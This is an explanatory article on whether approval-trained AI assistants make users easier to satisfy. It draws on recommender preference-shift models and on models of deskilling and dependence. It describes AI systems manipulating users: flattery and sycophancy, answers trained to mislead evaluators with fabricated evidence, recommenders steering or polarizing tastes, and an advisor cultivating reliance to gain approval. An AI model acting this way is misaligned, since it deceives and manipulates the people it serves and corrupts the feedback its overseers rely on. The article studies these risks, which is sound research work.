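# Do AI assistants make their users easier to satisfy? Predictions from recommender models and the evidence

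## What "easy to satisfy" could mean for the user of an assistant

A recommender system (or recommender) is software that chooses which existing items to show a person, such as the next video, the posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. Its operator usually trains it to raise engagement, meaning countable responses such as clicks, watch time and ratings. Because what people see affects what they come to like, mathematical models predict that a recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period will both match items to a user's tastes and shift those tastes toward ones that are easy to satisfy.

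Suppose someone opens a video app with a mild interest in cookery, jazz and the history of their town. Mild interests bring few clicks, and there are not many good videos about the town. If the same person comes to care intensely about a feud between two celebrities, the app can easily fill every evening with the thousands of clips about it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two reasons why some preferences produce more engagement than others: more content exists for them, and they are stronger. The paper's demonstration used simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

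An assistant is a language model that answers requests and does tasks in conversation, as ChatGPT does. It writes a new answer each time, so it isn't limited by a shortage of items as a video app is, and the hard part is getting the answer right. The counterpart of the celebrity-feud fan is therefore a user who approves of answers that took less work to produce or contain more mistakes, whatever the subject. Any drift would show up more in users' standards and habits of checking answers than in their favorite topics.

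*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies the worry to assistants through a thought experiment. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than urging her to keep good habits. The assistant soothes her, and she goes on eating badly and ends up sincerely content, though her earlier self might have been horrified. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) makes the same extension formally, by letting the quantity that a recommender maximizes stand for human approval of a language model. Both papers show that the idea can be stated for assistants, but they don't provide evidence that it happens.

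### Training on human approval

The comparison with recommenders has some basis in how companies build assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human judgments of answers, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a preference model (Lambert calls it a reward model) to predict those judgments. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

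Developers train current assistants only partly on approval. They also use example answers and problems where a program can check the result. Lambert describes the preference stage as mostly changing the assistant's style, with a smaller gain in ability.

It also matters whose approval counts. Usually, paid annotators judge the answers by written guidelines, but some companies have also used ordinary users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company thought a combination of changes had caused this behavior, probably including the users' ratings, since users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer.

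Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a preference model on the heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with return visits. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Engagement with an assistant can therefore mean coming back to it. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

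### The acceptance rule

A simple rule helps to sort out the ways in which a user could become easier to satisfy. Call the quality that an answer must seem to have before a user is content with it the acceptance threshold, *r*. The user is content when the perceived quality of the answer, *q*, reaches the threshold:

$$q \ge r$$

Perceived quality depends on the answer itself, on how the assistant presents it, and on the user's scrutiny, which is how closely and how ably the user checks for faults. One way to write this is

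$$q = m - s f + w p$$

Here *m* is what the answer would be worth without faults, *f* is the damage its faults do, and *s* is the share of that damage the user notices, from 0 to 1. The term *p* stands for confident, polished presentation, and *w* for the weight the user gives it. The formula is a way to organize the subject, not a law of psychology. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a simpler, related formula to analyze votes on chatbots.

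Two recent user studies support separating perceived quality from correctness. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's impressions of a model improved when it met their expectations and when they felt more capable afterward. Their actual performance on the tasks did not predict the change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an assistant with an objective manner lower on respect than an ordinary assistant and two that flattered them.

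One more quantity is necessary. Many users could do the task themselves, and the result would be worth something to them after they subtract the time and trouble. Call this unaided alternative *u*. A user who bears it in mind accepts an answer only if *q* reaches both *r* and *u*. The four candidates for an assistant's version of the drift are then four changes in the rule:

- Lower expectations: the threshold *r* falls. The user sees the same faults as before and minds them less.
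- Preference for confidence: presentation counts for more than correctness. Between two answers that would otherwise be worth the same, the user ranks a confident one with faults above a plain one without them, which happens when *wp* is greater than *sf*.
- Deskilling: the user loses the ability to do the task unaided, so that *s* and *u* both fall. Faults slip through, and the alternative gets worse.
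- Growing reliance: the user stops comparing *q* with *u*. The ability to do the task may be intact, but it no longer enters into the decision.

Studies usually measure reliance as the share of tasks for which people use the assistant or follow its advice. That share can rise because the assistant has improved, so a user who hands over more work has become easier to satisfy only if they have stopped comparing the results.

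Suppose Mira, an office manager, asks an assistant to summarize a long lease. The summary is confident and tidy but contains four errors. She would give the content 7 marks if it had no errors. She takes off a mark for each error she notices and adds one for the presentation. She notices three of the four errors, so the summary gets 5. That meets her threshold of 5, but she would give her own summary 6, even after allowing for the hour it would take, so she rejects the assistant's version and writes her own. The table shows her verdict on the same text after each change, made on its own.

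| | Perceived quality | Threshold | Her own summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 6 | rejects |
| Growing reliance | 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 | 5 | not considered | accepts |
| Deskilling | 7 − 1 + 1 = 7 | 5 | 4 | accepts |
| Preference for confidence | 7 − 3 + 4 = 8 | 5 | 6 | accepts |
| Lower expectations | 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 | 4 | 6 | rejects |

Lower expectations make no difference to Mira, because she can still do better herself and still remembers to ask whether she can. They would matter to a colleague who checks as well as she does but has no hour to spare, which makes writing his own summary worth only 2 to him. If his threshold falls from 6 to 5, he accepts the assistant's summary instead of rejecting it. The changes can also build on one another. Once Mira is no longer good at reading leases, a lower threshold can change what she accepts too.

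A record showing only that a user accepted an answer cannot show which of these things happened. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data, where votes cannot distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. To tell the possibilities apart, researchers have to intervene. They can plant a known error and see who finds it, change the tone without changing the content, or take the assistant away and see what people can still do.

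### Three questions to ask of any study

A fixed bias is a tendency users already had, while drift is a change in the same person, or in users as a group, over the course of use. If people have always been inclined to believe a confident speaker, an assistant can benefit from that without changing anyone. An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily the two can be confused. People judged answers under time limits, three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Some answers came from a model before it was trained on approval and some from the same model afterwards. Approval was between 6 and 14 percentage points higher for the trained model, but correctness barely improved. When the training used a preference model built from public votes on chatbots, people accepted 70% of the trained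 model's wrong answers about passages, against 47% of the original model's.

The answers had changed, with better-defended mistakes and fabricated evidence, but the judges had not become easier to satisfy, since no judge saw the same question twice or knew which version had written an answer. The distinction matters when a person switches to a more honest assistant. Someone with a fixed bias is no worse off after the switch, whereas someone whose standards have drifted keeps the new habits.

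To establish drift, a study needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, since people's standards and skills change for many reasons. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person's evaluations if those evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A study of assistants therefore needs to follow comparable people who use one less or not at all, rather than only measure the same users twice.

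Using an assistant can also make people harder to satisfy. Someone who has come across many invented references learns to check them. Better models can raise the quality that users expect, and the voters whom Chen and colleagues studied did become harder to satisfy over time. Some harms also don't make users easier to satisfy. For example, a person who can no longer write a letter unaided may depend on an assistant and still complain about every draft.

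An assistant could weaken a user's skills simply by doing the work, whether or not it was optimized for approval. People lose skills to tools that nobody trained on their approval. For example, drivers who always follow a navigation device may lose their sense of the route. The recommender prediction is narrower because it concerns an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases its reward during training. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives two conditions for an incentive to control a user's opinions. The content that the system selects must affect the opinions, and the changed opinions must affect the reward.

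For assistants, the doubtful step is whether a change in users affects the reward. When paid annotators judge single answers, a drop in users' standards changes the reward only to the extent that the annotators use assistants too. Users affect the reward more directly when training includes their thumbs ratings, hearts or return visits. Their approval can also influence the company's decisions. OpenAI released the April 2025 update partly because users in a small trial had liked it. The time horizon of the reward matters as well. The recommender prediction assumes a system that maximizes total reward over many future interactions. Carroll and colleagues instead liken standard training on human approval to a myopic system, which maximizes only the reward of the current interaction, or to one that people judge in retrospect. They add that a short horizon does not guarantee the absence of unwanted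 influence on users, since clickbait is rewarded immediately.

An assistant fully matches the recommender prediction only if the answer to all three questions is yes, because the prediction describes a loop. Training for approval changes what the system does, the system's behavior changes the user, and the changed user gives more approval for the same effort. If the user has not changed, the system has only found a weakness the user already had. If the user has changed but is no easier to please, the change does not lead to more approval. If the change would have happened without training on approval, it is a side effect of a useful tool. That side effect may be serious, but it needs a different remedy because changing the reward would not remove it. The cleanest test would give similar people one of two assistants that differ only in how strongly their developers trained them for approval,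 let them work with it for months, and then have everyone judge the same set of flawed answers.

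## Recommender models in which tastes drift toward what is easy to satisfy

The prediction about recommenders rests on mathematical models, and its strength depends on what those models assume about people. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes a user's tastes at time *t* with a list of numbers, the preference vector *u*, and describes each item with a matching list, *x*. Each place in the lists stands for a feature, such as how much a video is about cookery. To get the engagement from an item, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

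$$\text{engagement}_t = u_t \cdot x_t$$

Suppose a user's taste is 0.8 for cookery and 0.2 for jazz. A video with features of 0.9 for cookery and 0.1 for jazz yields 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while a jazz video with those features reversed yields 0.26.

At each step, the recommender shows the user a slate, a list of items it selects based on earlier slates and choices. The user picks one item. The slate also changes the user's internal state, which includes the preference vector *u* and anything else that affects later behavior, such as expectations about what the app will show next. A recommender can therefore raise engagement either by finding items that fit *u* or by changing *u* so that the available items fit it better.

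The formula reflects both reasons why some tastes produce more engagement than others. Plentiful content makes a close match between *x* and *u* more likely. A stronger taste means larger numbers in *u*, and doubling those numbers doubles the engagement from the same item.

The formula also assigns no value to the change in tastes itself. It always scores items by the user's current tastes. If a love of celebrity feuds replaces a love of cookery, the feud clips get full marks under the new tastes, and nothing is deducted for the loss of the old ones. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could overwrite someone's preferences completely and still count as performing well.

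### When steering pays

Suppose a user's present taste, A, yields engagement of 0.6 per session, and taste B would yield 0.9. Moving the user from A to B takes five sessions of unfamiliar items, which yield 0.3 each. Over *N* sessions, total engagement is 0.6*N* if the recommender leaves the user at A. If it steers the user to B, the total is 5 × 0.3 + 0.9(*N* − 5), or 0.9*N* − 3.

| Sessions | Leave the user at taste A | Steer the user to taste B |
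|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 42.0 |

Optimization favors steering only if the horizon is longer than ten sessions. A myopic system never starts steering because it considers only the next session, which yields 0.3 with steering and 0.6 without.

Developers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* sessions away counts for γ^*k* of its value. If this user stays indefinitely, steering yields more discounted reward when γ^5 is greater than one half, or γ is above about 0.87. Carroll and colleagues set γ to 0 for their myopic systems and 0.99 for their long-horizon ones.

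Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. That first showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. If the system scores each step by Bob's tastes at the time, it gets the highest total by converting him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. More generally, they state that under weak conditions, maximizing this kind of reward over a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user.

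A recommender with an incentive to change its users may not learn to act on it during training. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with a simulated recommender of political content that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The recommender consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations because this made its later ones succeed more reliably. In the paper's formal model, a recommender can learn such a strategy from clicks alone, without any direct measure of opinions.

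One obvious remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it pursues only immediate reward, but this is difficult. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learners could take an action that lowered their current reward by half a point and raised their reward at the next step by a full point. Each learner was rewarded only for the current step, so it should have avoided the action, and under ordinary training it almost always did. An outer loop was then added that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to take the action did better over time, so they were less likely to be replaced. With large populations, learners meant to be myopic often ended up taking it.

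In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop improved click prediction and made users' interests change faster and further. It also changed who used the service. Users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them, and after a few hundred steps the audience was typically a single type of user. A system's scores can therefore also improve because demanding users have left, which makes users as a group easier to satisfy even if nobody's standards have changed.

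A company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best retention runs a similar outer loop by hand. Krueger and colleagues did not study that case, but they raised the same concern about training on human feedback, where a system could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

### Measuring the shift in simulated users

Carroll and colleagues wanted to estimate such shifts before a company releases a recommender. Their simulation represented tastes and items as angles on a circle, and engagement was highest when an item's angle matched the user's taste. Users started with tastes around 130 degrees.

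The simulation spread items evenly around the circle and created two easy spots, at 80 and 270 degrees, by making users there choose less randomly, so that they picked items that fitted them better. It also assumed that users gradually adopt whatever tastes they expect to be most rewarding, given what the app has been showing them. The experiment therefore tested whether a recommender would exploit users whose tastes can be moved in this way, not whether real people's tastes can be.

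The long-horizon system drove preferences into one small region of the circle, and the myopic system did so to a much lesser degree.

To judge whether a shift is a problem, one needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use the term "safe shifts" for changes in taste that designers are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning. They tried two baselines:

- Initial preferences: the tastes that the user had at the start, as if nothing should change.
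- Natural shifts: the tastes that the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender.

The method estimates how much engagement the items the user chose would have produced under the baseline tastes. If someone now gets 0.9 from a feud clip but would have got 0.1 with their old tastes, the gap is 0.8. The researchers added the engagement under current tastes to the engagement under each baseline to get one overall score. They also trained a "penalized" system to maximize that score instead of engagement alone.

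| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original tastes. It scored 35% lower overall than the myopic system, which scored 40% lower than the penalized one. The 40% gap is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized system was trained on the measure the researchers used to grade it. The penalized system also produced about 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon system, which a company might not accept.

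Both baselines have weaknesses. Using initial preferences treats every change in taste as suspect, including coming to love opera. It can also lock in a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using a system that scores everything by his initial tastes, the system will keep recommending conspiracy theories to him.

Treating natural shifts as safe lets tastes change, but a random feed also influences users. In the simulation, it moved most users toward one of the two easy-to-satisfy tastes, while the systems trained on engagement pushed them toward the other. "Natural" therefore means only "without this recommender's choices", and a natural shift may or may not be good for the user. Since no list of safe shifts can be complete, the method will also penalize some harmless changes.

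On a real platform, designers would have to infer tastes from clicks. When Carroll and colleagues did this in the simulation, the long-horizon system appeared less harmful than it was, with an estimated overall score of 8.91 instead of its actual 6.33. The ranking of the systems stayed the same.

### Drift without a long horizon

In other models, tastes drift even though the recommender never plans ahead. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies matrix factorization, a common method that infers a user's tastes from past reactions. The system is trained only to predict reactions accurately, and it shows items with high predicted scores more often. The paper assumes that people slightly reinforce their own opinions, so they like a promising item a little more than the system predicted and an unpromising one a little less. Each time the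 system corrects its estimate, the user's next reaction is again more extreme than the estimate.

The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the estimated preference vector grows at every step. In the simulations, the chance that a user would like a given item moved toward either 0 or 1. Even when only one item in a thousand belonged to a certain type, the recommender showed more and more of that type to a user who was initially interested in it. This differs from the account in which tastes drift toward whatever is plentiful.

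Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from biased assimilation, the tendency to move toward content one already likes and away from content one dislikes. In the notation used above, their rule is

$$u_{t+1} \propto u_t + \eta\,(u_t \cdot x_t)\,x_t$$

where η sets how impressionable the user is, and the symbol ∝ means that the new vector is rescaled to length 1. If *u* · *x* is positive, the user moves toward the item. If it is negative, the user moves away.

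Under this rule, maximizing engagement is almost trivial, because a recommender can pick any item the user likes even slightly and show it repeatedly until the liking nears its maximum. If η is 0.1 and the initial liking is 0.1 out of a maximum of 1, the formula gives a liking of 0.25 after 10 showings, 0.74 after 25 and more than 0.99 after 50.

No taste is easier to satisfy than any other in this model, since all can reach maximum satisfaction. The user comes to want whatever the recommender keeps showing. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes converge on the nearest item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They show that a random mix of items, in the right proportions, can avoid this by keeping tastes approximately where they started, whereas always showing the closest available item still pulls the user toward that item.

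*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a recommender that learns from each response and assumes that tastes are fixed. The more it relies on what has already worked instead of experimenting, the more it can polarize its users.

These models affect the choice of remedy. A shorter horizon should help if drift comes from long-horizon optimization. But if people grow fond of what they see, a myopic system will also cause drift, and showing a wider variety of items is a better remedy.

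### Users who get used to things

All of these results depend on how people respond to repetition. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that modelers should take their assumptions from experimental psychology, and compare three effects:

- Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often. In one experiment that the paper cites, each additional view of a product design raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.
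- Operant conditioning: people move toward things that turn out better than expected and away from things that disappoint them.
- Hedonic adaptation: the pleasure or displeasure of something new fades, and people return to a baseline. In another cited experiment, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening.

Curmei and colleagues represent hedonic adaptation as a pull toward a fixed baseline taste, *ū*. If it is the only effect, tastes return to the baseline whatever the recommender shows, and steering is pointless. Combined with mere exposure, it gives

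$$u_{t+1} - u_t = a\,(x_t - u_t) + h\,(\bar u - u_t)$$

where *a* is the strength of exposure and *h* the strength of adaptation. If the recommender keeps showing one item, this user's taste settles at (*ax* + *hū*)/(*a* + *h*). In the paper's simulations *a* was 0.1 and *h* was 0.01, which would put the resting point ten elevenths of the way toward the item. Adaptation of that strength biased the drift without stopping it. With equal strengths, the taste would settle halfway.

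In the two-taste example, suppose the user keeps slipping back toward A, and the recommender must spend one session in three on items that yield 0.3 to keep the user at B. The average yield after the move falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and steering raises the total yield only beyond 20 sessions instead of 10. If keeping the user at B takes every second session, the average falls to 0.6, the same as leaving the user alone. The recommender then never makes up the yield it lost during the move, so a long-horizon system should not steer at all.

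Operant conditioning can reverse the prediction, so that good recommendations make the user harder to satisfy. In the simulations, these recommendations raised the user's expectations until nothing was a pleasant surprise. Even a small disappointment could then start a decline in interest that ended in boredom. But Curmei and colleagues found no sign of these swings in the psychological literature they reviewed, and took this as a reason to test their formula on real data.

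Hedonic adaptation can make an assistant's users either harder or easier to satisfy. The classic finding, from research on lottery winners and people with paralysis, is that happiness returns to its usual level after circumstances change, which can mean that people's standards have adjusted. Users who get used to excellent answers may stop being impressed by them, and users who get used to mediocre answers may stop complaining.

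Curmei and colleagues say that Carroll and colleagues based their model on an economic theory of how people choose new preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. They also say that the model by Kalimeris and colleagues may get cause and effect wrong, because the system's estimate of a user's tastes directly affects the real tastes. Both criticisms seem fair, but they weaken the numerical results more than the basic argument about incentives, which requires only that some lasting and profitable change in tastes be possible.

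### Evidence from real platforms

Kalimeris and colleagues report an experiment on Facebook. The company identified users who had been shown borderline nudity, which its rules allowed, in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. It cut the ranking score of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users for three weeks and compared these users with a control group of the same size. The treated group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

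The experiment is good evidence that the recommender had been showing these people too much of one thing, but weak evidence about whether their preferences had shifted, because it measured what people saw and did rather than what they had come to like. A simple change to the ranking also increased interactions, which fits poorly with the idea that the system had skillfully molded its users for profit.

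Other findings are mixed. Curmei and colleagues cite several audits, published between 2019 and 2021, in which real systems did not produce the strong polarization or extremism that theoretical models imply. They also cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues to show that recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own. Lankireddy and colleagues cite the same study to show that movie recommendations narrowed over time and that people who followed them had a good experience. They also cite 2013 work by Adomavicius and colleagues, who found that the ratings displayed with recommended products influenced people's preferences when they consumed the products.

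This evidence makes it plausible that recommenders influence tastes, at least in the short term, but it counts against the most dramatic models, in which everyone ends up at an extreme. It does not settle the narrower prediction that tastes drift toward what is easy to satisfy. A person could become obsessed with celebrity feuds without changing their politics, and a feed may narrow because the recommender has become better at identifying what the person already liked. A more direct test would randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender and, months later, ask them all to rate the same items outside the app.

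### What must hold for an assistant

For an assistant, *u* would stand for the user's standards and habits of checking. The same effort must then earn the system more approval under some standards than under others, which is likely as long as answers contain faults that a user can overlook. This advantage shrinks as answers improve, because careless and careful readers have the same reason to approve of an answer with no faults.

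The assistant's behavior must also be able to change those standards. Carroll and colleagues assumed the equivalent about their simulated users, so experiments with people are needed to test whether it holds for assistants.

Training must then reflect the benefit of changing users' tastes. A reward for single answers doesn't count benefits that arrive weeks later, so training would need a reward measured across many sessions with the same users, or an outer loop such as choosing between versions by how well they retain users.

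Steering can increase total yield only if users also stay long enough. The simulated users in the 2022 paper had to choose something from every slate, but real users can switch to a competitor. In the two-taste example, suppose that each of the five low-yield sessions carries a 10% risk that the user leaves for good, and that there is no such risk otherwise. Only 59% of users then reach taste B, and the expected yield from that point on is 0.53 per session for each user who started. Since this is below the 0.6 expected without steering, steering never increases total yield, however long the horizon.

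Moving a user to taste B required five sessions that the user did not much enjoy. An assistant might not need such a period, because flattery and confident presentation can please people immediately. If those habits also made users less critical over time, a myopic system would produce the drift without first sacrificing approval. This process would be closer to the models of Kalimeris and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern than to deliberate long-term steering.

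Finally, the change in tastes has to last, and rising expectations could cancel it. Skills may differ from tastes, because people don't usually recover a lost skill just by waiting. Formal models of dependence on assistants cover this possibility.

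## Formal models of users who come to depend on an assistant

Recommender models describe what a user likes. A model of dependence also needs a variable for what the user can still do alone, or for how often the user defers to the assistant. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) tracks a person's skill at a task as they delegate more or less of it to an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) tracks how much of a person's behavior follows an advisor's suggestions. The AI in Huang and Vishnoi's model has no goals, whereas Oberman's advisor gets more approval from users who depend on it.

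### Skill that fades without practice

Imagine a student who faces a long series of similar translation exercises, does some alone and gives the rest to an AI. The student's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The AI's skill, θ_a, is fixed. The expected error in a piece of work is the square of the distance from perfection, so the student's error is *e* = (1 − θ)² and the AI's is *e_a* = (1 − θ_a)². The letter *p* here stands for the share of exercises the student delegates. Huang and Vishnoi's first equation gives the rate at which skill changes:

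$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\,\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

Their second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes, which depends on the gap between the two errors:

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,\big[e - e_a\big]$$

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is faster when the student does more exercises alone and has more left to learn. Δ*p*θ represents forgetting, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, delegation rises when the student makes larger errors than the AI and falls when the AI makes larger ones. The constant κ sets how quickly the student adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

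If delegation *p* stays fixed, skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the decay strength. With a decay strength of 2 and delegation of 0.3, that is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. A small increase in delegation slightly lowers the skill a student ends up with.

The result changes once delegation responds to performance. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the only intermediate equilibrium is where the student's skill is also 0.5, so that student and AI do equally well, and delegation is 1/3, so that learning and forgetting cancel out. This equilibrium is a saddle point, which means that some paths lead into it but almost any small disturbance sends the student away from it. The two stable outcomes are the extremes, either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation.

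Suppose two students both start at skill 0.5. One delegates 30% of the exercises, which makes the first bracket 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, so her skill rises. She starts to outperform the AI, so she delegates less and practices more. The other delegates 36%, which makes the bracket −0.04. His skill falls below the AI's, so he delegates more and practices less.

| Initial delegation | Final skill if delegation stays fixed | Final skill if delegation follows performance |
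|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | approaches 1 |
| 36% | 0.47 | approaches 0 |

Every skill level has such a tipping point, and it is lower for weaker students. At the default adjustment speed (κ = 3), the paper's approximation gives about 24% for a student with skill 0.4. The final skill of 0 is a simplification. In the general version, skill falls to the level the person keeps without practice.

With a better AI, users end up with low skill from a wider range of starting points, because they delegate more as long as the AI outperforms them, and a better AI outperforms more people. With an AI of skill 0.5, a student of skill 0.8 can start by delegating up to about 62% of the exercises and still recover, since her own work is visibly better. If the AI's skill is also 0.8, her tipping point drops to 11%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that increasing the AI's skill never raises the tipping point.

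At first, a student who starts at skill 0.4 and delegates 30% of the exercises has a lower average error (0.327) than they would working alone (0.36). But that student is past the tipping point and ends up delegating everything, so their error on each exercise becomes the AI's error of 0.25. Without the AI, the student's error would have approached zero.

That comparison assumes that practice eventually makes everyone perfect and that the AI does not improve. If the AI is better than the student could ever become, full delegation produces better translations, and the student loses only the skill. Losing it could still make the student easier to satisfy, because their unaided translations would be worse and they would be less able to check the AI's work. The model includes only the first of these effects.

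In this model, the student becomes dependent because the feedback covers today's exercises but not the practice missed by delegating them. The feedback is accurate, and the student delegates more only after it shows that the AI does better work. No one in the model is trying to make the student dependent, since the AI makes no choices and the equations include no reward for its developer.

The remedies therefore act on the student's decisions. One is to make delegation less attractive, for example by adding extra steps or a rule that rewards practice. If this deterred students as much as an extra 0.11 of error would, the AI of skill 0.5 would be only as attractive as one of skill 0.4. For a student of skill 0.4, the tipping point would rise from about 24% to 43%. Students could also cut back faster whenever the AI does worse than they do, or teachers could penalize AI-written work that they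 detect.

There were still two outcomes when Huang and Vishnoi added random noise, several skills, or an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others. If students also learn from reading the AI's answers, the low outcome moves above zero but does not disappear. Students who overestimate the AI are more likely to end up at the low outcome, so an assistant that sounds more capable than it is could lead more students to it.

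Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to data from real people. They propose a test in which researchers regularly give people randomly chosen tasks to do alone, estimate the tipping point, and check whether people on opposite sides of it diverge over time. Experiments that take the assistant away can show whether skill falls, but researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer to find a tipping point.

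### An advisor that gains from reliance

Oberman starts with the idea that an AI that only gives advice must be safe because people can always ignore it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to get to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

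The model calls the share of behavior that follows the advice ε. From one round to the next it changes by the rule

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the advisor's message builds new reliance. A plain helpful answer has an η of 0. An engaging, flattering or dependence-building message has a positive η. Because the rule multiplies η by 1 − ε, each such message adds less when the user already relies heavily on the advisor.

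If η is 0.1 in every round, reliance grows as follows:

| Messages sent | Reliance with no fading | Reliance with 5% fading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| Long run | 100% | 67% |

In each round, the advisor chooses between answering plainly and cultivating reliance, aiming to maximize the user's approval. Approval has two parts. The first depends on the message, and is lower for a message that cultivates reliance because that message is slightly less useful. The second is αε, a bonus that grows with reliance because a user who already defers to the advisor questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

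Suppose α is 1, a cultivating message costs 0.1 of approval, and nothing fades. The first such message raises reliance by 0.1, which adds 0.1 to approval in every later round. The advisor discounts future approval by a factor γ per round, so this stream is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). That exceeds the cost of 0.1 if γ is above one half. In general, with *c* for the cost, the patience threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c\,(1-\delta)}$$

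At or below this value, the advisor's best policy is to always answer plainly, and any existing reliance fades at rate δ. Above it, the advisor gains by cultivating reliance, at least while reliance is low.

When γ is 0.55, the first cultivating message yields 0.122 and the second 0.110, but a third would yield only 0.099, too little to justify sending it. The best policy is therefore to cultivate twice, which brings reliance to 19%, and then answer plainly. A more patient advisor, with a higher γ, cultivates for longer. It stops once reliance reaches one third if γ is 0.6, and about 99% if γ is 0.99.

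This is close to the recommender prediction, since the advisor gives up some approval now to gain a user who is easier to please later. But Oberman assumes the most important step, that reliance makes users easier to please. The bonus α is an input to the model, and if it is zero, the advisor never cultivates reliance. People who depend on an assistant might rate the same answer higher, but they might also complain more because more is at stake for them. Experiments would have to measure how dependence changes their ratings.

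### Session length and other safeguards

Oberman next asks what happens if reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. In this example, a cultivating message still lowers the advisor's payoff by 0.1 but raises reliance by only one percentage point, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. If the advisor sends one in the first round of a fifteen-round session, the discounted gain over the remaining fourteen rounds is 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a sixteen-round session, the gain is 0.102, so the message is worth sending.

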